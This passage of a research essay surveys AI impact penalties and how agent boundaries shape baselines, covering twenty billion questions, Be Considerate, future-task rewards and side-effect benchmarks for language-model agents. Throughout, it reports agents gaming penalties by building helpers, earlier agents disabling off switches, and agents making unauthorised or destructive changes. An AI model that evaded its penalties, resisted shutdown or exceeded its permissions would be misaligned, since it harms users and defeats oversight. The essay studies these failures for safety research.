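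The argument is convincing up to a point, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is philosophical rather than a formal proof. But their conclusion is about any measurement of agency, while their supporting claims are mostly about "many" or "nearly all" systems, or about some cases in which two frames disagree. Some systems, plausibly including a person driving to work, might count as agents in every frame that anyone would seriously propose. Their agency would still be relative to a frame in principle, but the choice of frame would make no practical difference.

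Abel and colleagues also call the observer's choices "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim than calling them choices. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but once the frame is fixed, so is the speed, and physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames. Cartesian frames are a modest start on such rules for agents. Facts can also show that a frame is wrong. In Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation, for instance, treating a country as one agent gave good predictions under only some voting rules.

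Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it is useful to understand certain systems in terms of beliefs and desires. Abel and colleagues leave the details to future work, but we can try the idea on the car.

Two descriptions of a self-driving car predict the same behaviour on ordinary roads. In the first, the whole car is an agent whose goal is to reach the airport. In the second, only the planner is the agent, and lane-keeping is a device in its environment that follows the lines. The predictions differ if someone repaints the lines to lead into a field. Under the first description, the car should ignore the paint, because the field is not on the way to the airport. Under the second, it should follow the lines into the field, at least until the planner intervenes.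 If the car does drive into the field, the second description has predicted better, and lane-keeping belongs outside the agent.

An observer cannot choose the result of that test, but the boundary still depends on the observer, because one who could calculate the behaviour of every circuit in the car would not need to describe any part of it as an agent. Observers with ordinary abilities who ask the same question should still tend to agree on the boundary. Someone who only wants to know when the car will arrive can use either frame, and may reasonably prefer the shorter one.

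But the best frame for prediction may be a bad one for safety. Suppose engineers replace the planner and the controller with a single neural network, trained to reach its destination on all kinds of roads, including some with misleading lines. The network ignores the lines and stays on the road, so the most useful explanation puts steering inside the agent. If doing nothing then means that the agent stops steering, a stepwise penalty on both gains and losses will still favour spilling the coffee, even though the designer has chosen the frame that best explains the car.

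## Can an impact measure be made insensitive to the boundary?

The boundary that best predicts a car's behaviour can still give the car a bad incentive, so a designer may prefer a measure that gives the same result wherever the boundary is drawn. An impact penalty depends on the boundary through its baseline, which usually requires a no-op, and through its deviation measure, which usually takes a maximum over the agent's policies. A measure that used neither a no-op nor a maximum over policies would avoid this dependence.

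### Changes in the world instead of options

In 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by a very long list of features and penalising an agent for changing them, an idea known as "twenty billion questions". Naiff and Goel suggest features such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

E[maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|]

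where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in the present state s, and s′ is the baseline state. The penalty is the largest change in any single feature, averaged over chance.

The formula is non-indexical because it compares two worlds without referring to what the agent could do in either. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong explains why an independent helper does not get around the measure under the inaction baseline. If the helper breaks a vase, the vase differs from its counterpart in the world where the agent never did anything. That difference is the same whether the agent, a helper or a rolling boulder broke the vase, so the measure does not require a definition of a subagent.

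The stepwise baseline removes this protection. As with attainable utility, once the helper is running, the agent can avoid any further penalty by doing nothing, no matter how many features there are.

Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts anyway, because without them it misses all delayed effects. With rollouts, building the helper incurs an immediate penalty for whatever the helper will do while the agent is idle. Armstrong answered that this one penalty might still be smaller than the penalty for doing the task in any safe way.

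Krakovna also pointed out that an agent driving on a winding road could have an incentive to build a helper to drive for it. If the agent steers, it incurs a penalty at every bend, because doing nothing would have meant a crash. Building a helper incurs the penalty only once, after which the agent does nothing. In effect, the agent lowers its total penalty by redrawing the boundary so that the steering belongs to its environment.

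An impact measure without the maximum over policies still uses the no-op. The example here has two features of the car, whether it is undamaged and whether the coffee is in the cup, and assumes that a crash spills the coffee. The table gives the average change in the two features, which separates the outcomes better than the largest change does.

| Outcome | Baseline: crashed | Baseline: undamaged, coffee in the cup |
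| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, coffee intact | 1 | 0 |
| Driving, coffee spilled | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Crashed | 0 | 1 |

If lane-keeping is part of the agent and the comparison starts on a bend, the baseline is a crash and the ranking is the reverse of what the designer wants. Relative reachability had the same fault when it counted gains as well as losses.

However, the designer can start the inaction baseline while the car is parked. Doing nothing then leaves the car undamaged and the coffee in the cup, whichever program steers, so the second column applies under both boundaries. This works whenever every candidate no-op is harmless at the start. It would work for a humanoid lying in its crate but not for one already standing on a ladder. As with any inaction baseline, though, the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work, and after a year on the road the car is compared with one that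 has been parked for a year.

Using the starting state as the baseline removes the no-op. The measure then needs only the values of fixed functions in states that actually occur, which resembles Jiang's condition for boundary-invariance. But the agent again has a reason to interfere with changes that other people make.

The designer still has to choose the features. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison, so the features have to reflect what people care about. Some features may also describe the agent itself. If the features include a humanoid robot's joint angles, the robot incurs a penalty for moving at all. To leave them out, the designer has to say which joints belong to the robot.

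The measure in "Twenty billion questions" treats the agent and an independent helper alike, but it also gives up the limit on power that attainable utility was meant to provide. A robot standing next to the red button has changed nothing until it presses the button, so the measure does not limit the power of the agent or the helper.

### What others can still achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, kept value functions but used other people's. In their basic set-up, the agent finishes its task and then others act in the same place. At its last step, the agent receives

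α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own task reward, s′ is its final state, and V is a value function that someone else might have, with probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's prospects. One variant replaces the average over value functions with the worst case. Another replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them.

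The approach was tested in a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. In the version where both agents act at once, the first agent receives a share α₂ of the second agent's reward.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
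| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by a further 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only once α₂ exceeds 1. A very small amount of consideration for the second agent therefore prevents most of the harm, at least in a world this simple.

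This approach does well on the driving example. Suppose a passenger's value is 10 if the trip continues with the coffee intact, 8 if the coffee spills, and 0 if the car crashes. These numbers are the same whether or not lane-keeping is part of the agent. The formula uses neither a no-op nor a maximum over the agent's own policies.

It does require a boundary around everyone else, because somebody has to decide whose value functions to include, even though Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't require the designer to say how many other agents exist. They would also consider "reactive processes" such as waterways and the climate. If the lane-keeping program is included, the agent earns reward for whatever that program's value function favours. If the designer includes every machine in the environment, the agent can raise its reward by building machines that are easy to satisfy. Critch's measure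 of leaks across a boundary would not settle which machines to include, since it gave no single answer for lane-keeping either.

A value function also depends on what its owner can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that maximise one user's empowerment and thereby reduce a bystander's. In 106 layouts where this happened, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. To compute the sum, the assistant must know which actions the bystander can take, which the paper describes as potentially unrealistic when there are many bystanders. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to whole populations, taking a model of how people behave as given.

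Moving the boundary from the agent to the people around it still seems like progress, because people rarely disagree about where a passenger's boundary is, and a designer who wants to protect passengers needs to know something about them anyway. Other difficulties have little to do with boundaries: Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have no method for obtaining realistic value functions or for comparing different people's scales, and their agent may avoid finishing its task so that it never has to account for the harm it has done.

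### Future tasks

Side effects matter partly because someone may want to do something else in the same place later. A broken vase cannot hold flowers. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks:

β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach a particular goal state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, and β is a weight. F gives every possible goal state the same probability, so the designer does not have to list side effects.

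In this form, the reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere. For example, the agent might take away a person's food because some future task could involve that food. Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. They replaced Nᵢ(s) with the larger of the two agents' step counts, so the agent gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that this change removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

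Their experiments reused the sushi and box gridworlds and added others, in which the agent could break a vase in its path or trap two boxes while collecting coins. The table shows the average number of undesired effects per episode after training.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
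| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Only the version with a reference agent avoided every problem, and using a neural network made it less reliable. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, while the network still reduced side effects from 3 to about 1. These 2020 results showed that the idea worked in principle, but doing nothing was again easy to define in such simple worlds.

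The method still uses the agent's boundary in both ways. Nᵢ counts the steps of the agent's own best policy, and Krakovna and colleagues assume someone has supplied the baseline policy. On the bend, with γ set to 1, the share of future tasks that earn a reward is as follows.

| Outcome | Reference agent, lane-keeping in the agent | Reference agent, lane-keeping in the environment | No reference agent |
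| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, coffee intact | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving, coffee spilled | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Crashed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If lane-keeping is part of the agent, the reference agent has crashed, and the only task it can complete is being crashed. The agent therefore has no reason to protect the coffee. Dropping the reference agent gives the right order under both boundaries but brings back interference.

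The same thing happened when the starting state replaced the inaction baseline in "twenty billion questions". This is hard to avoid, because a measure that leaves other people's changes alone has to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway, and that requires some view of what the agent is.

The maximum over policies is easier to replace. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that, without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case of their own reward in which all the value functions belong to the agent. If the residents of a house will do the next task, the designer could count the steps they would need rather than the steps the agent would need.

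### The worst case over several boundaries

A designer who cannot choose between boundaries might use them all. Let B be a list of plausible boundaries. For each boundary b, let s′_b be the baseline state and d_b the deviation measure that it implies. The penalty is then

max over b in B of d_b(s; s′_b)

None of the proposals above does this, but the driving example is a simple place to try it. The table uses relative reachability with the stepwise baseline, first counting only losses (which Krakovna and colleagues call the truncated difference) and then counting both losses and gains (the absolute difference).

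| Outcome | Losses only: lane-keeping in agent / environment | Worst case | Gains and losses: lane-keeping in agent / environment | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, coffee intact | 0 / 0 | 0 | 2/3 / 0 | 2/3 |
| Driving, coffee spilled | 0 / 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 / 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Crashed | 0 / 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 / 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the measure counts only losses, the worst case ranks the actions in the order the designer wants. If it also counts gains, careful driving scores as badly as crashing, and the agent's best option is to spill the coffee.

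Taking the worst case therefore works if the bad boundaries only miss harm, but not if they raise false alarms. When only losses count, a crashed baseline produces no penalties, so the maximum is the penalty from the other boundary. When gains count, the crashed baseline makes staying on the road look like a large impact, and taking the maximum preserves that error.

Even the successful version depends on the idle car crashing. If, under a third boundary, a backup system would have parked the idle car with more fuel in its tank, careful driving would count as a loss too. Counting only losses also led earlier agents to disable their off switches. If disabling the switch removes none of the agent's options under any boundary on the list, the worst-case loss is still zero.

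Averaging is no better unless the designer already favours one boundary. Let p be the weight on the boundary that puts lane-keeping in the environment. With gains and losses counted, the three scores are

2(1 − p)/3, 1/3 and 2p/3

They are in the right order only if p is greater than 1/2. With equal weights, all three are 1/3, so the penalty has no effect on the choice.

The list of boundaries can also be too long to check. If each of the humanoid's 53 motor drives could fall on either side of the boundary, there would be 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, boundaries. Adding a boundary to the list can raise the worst-case penalty but never lower it, so a designer who adds boundaries out of caution may end up with a robot that does best by staying still.

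### Side effects of language-model agents

Most recent benchmarks for language-model agents avoid these difficulties by controlling the environment. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives an agent 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agent is a language model that writes and runs code. The baseline is a snapshot of the databases before the agent starts, and the protected state is everything in them that the task does not require the agent to change.

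Nobody else uses the copy, so the agent caused every difference between the two snapshots. The starting state is then also the state that inaction would have produced, and interference cannot arise. This arrangement suits a test but is not available in a working office, where other people change the same calendars and files.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also starts from a known state, but it defines the protected state by permission. It counts the changes in

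W \ A

where W is the set of changes that the agent made, A is the set that the user authorised, including minor bookkeeping, and the slash means "in W but not in A". The formula contains no maximum over policies, and an agent that does nothing makes no unauthorised changes. The difficult line to draw is around the user's permission, and the results depend on it heavily. The overall rate of 15.2% falls to 7.6% if one counts only the changes visible to outsiders. When a request was ambiguous, the benchmark authorised no changes, because the agent should have asked first. Agents made changes anyway in 38.8% of those runs.

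Three people who had not written the benchmark checked a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. The definition of permission is therefore reasonable, though the reviewers could not agree on some cases.

The 11 models differed greatly. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. In a smaller study with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

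Other researchers have put penalties into training or into the choice of actions. *RLVP* (2026) penalises commands that seriously damage a live file system, such as deleting a database. The penalty reduced harmful actions roughly sixfold, and the agent took about as many actions as before. The small model tested rarely completed its tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is little evidence of how much the penalty would hinder a capable agent. The penalty needs no baseline because the environment flags destructive commands directly, but it cannot cover damage that nobody thought to flag.

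*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) uses an approach that protects other people's interests, much as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed. It studies agents that do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising such harm reduced the share of risky favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

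*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* requires a baseline action, which is harder to choose in text games because they have no obvious way to do nothing. The paper uses whichever available action breaks the fewest ethical rules. In one game, the penalty reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, against a target of 10%.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), the protected state is the agent's own finished work. The agent reaches a verified correct result, which serves as the baseline, and a user then falsely claims that the result is wrong. In the 365-task benchmark, agents damaged work they had just completed more often than work backed by saved evidence.

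It also found that the same model did damage at a different rate, and in different ways, when the researchers changed its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. In *ClawsBench* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs with a harness called OpenClaw after a warning that authentication was disabled. With another harness, Codex, it received the same warning and continued as normal.

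Counting changes in a database gives the same total whether the harness belongs to the agent or its environment. But the total describes the model and harness together, so a developer who replaces the harness has to measure the side effects again.
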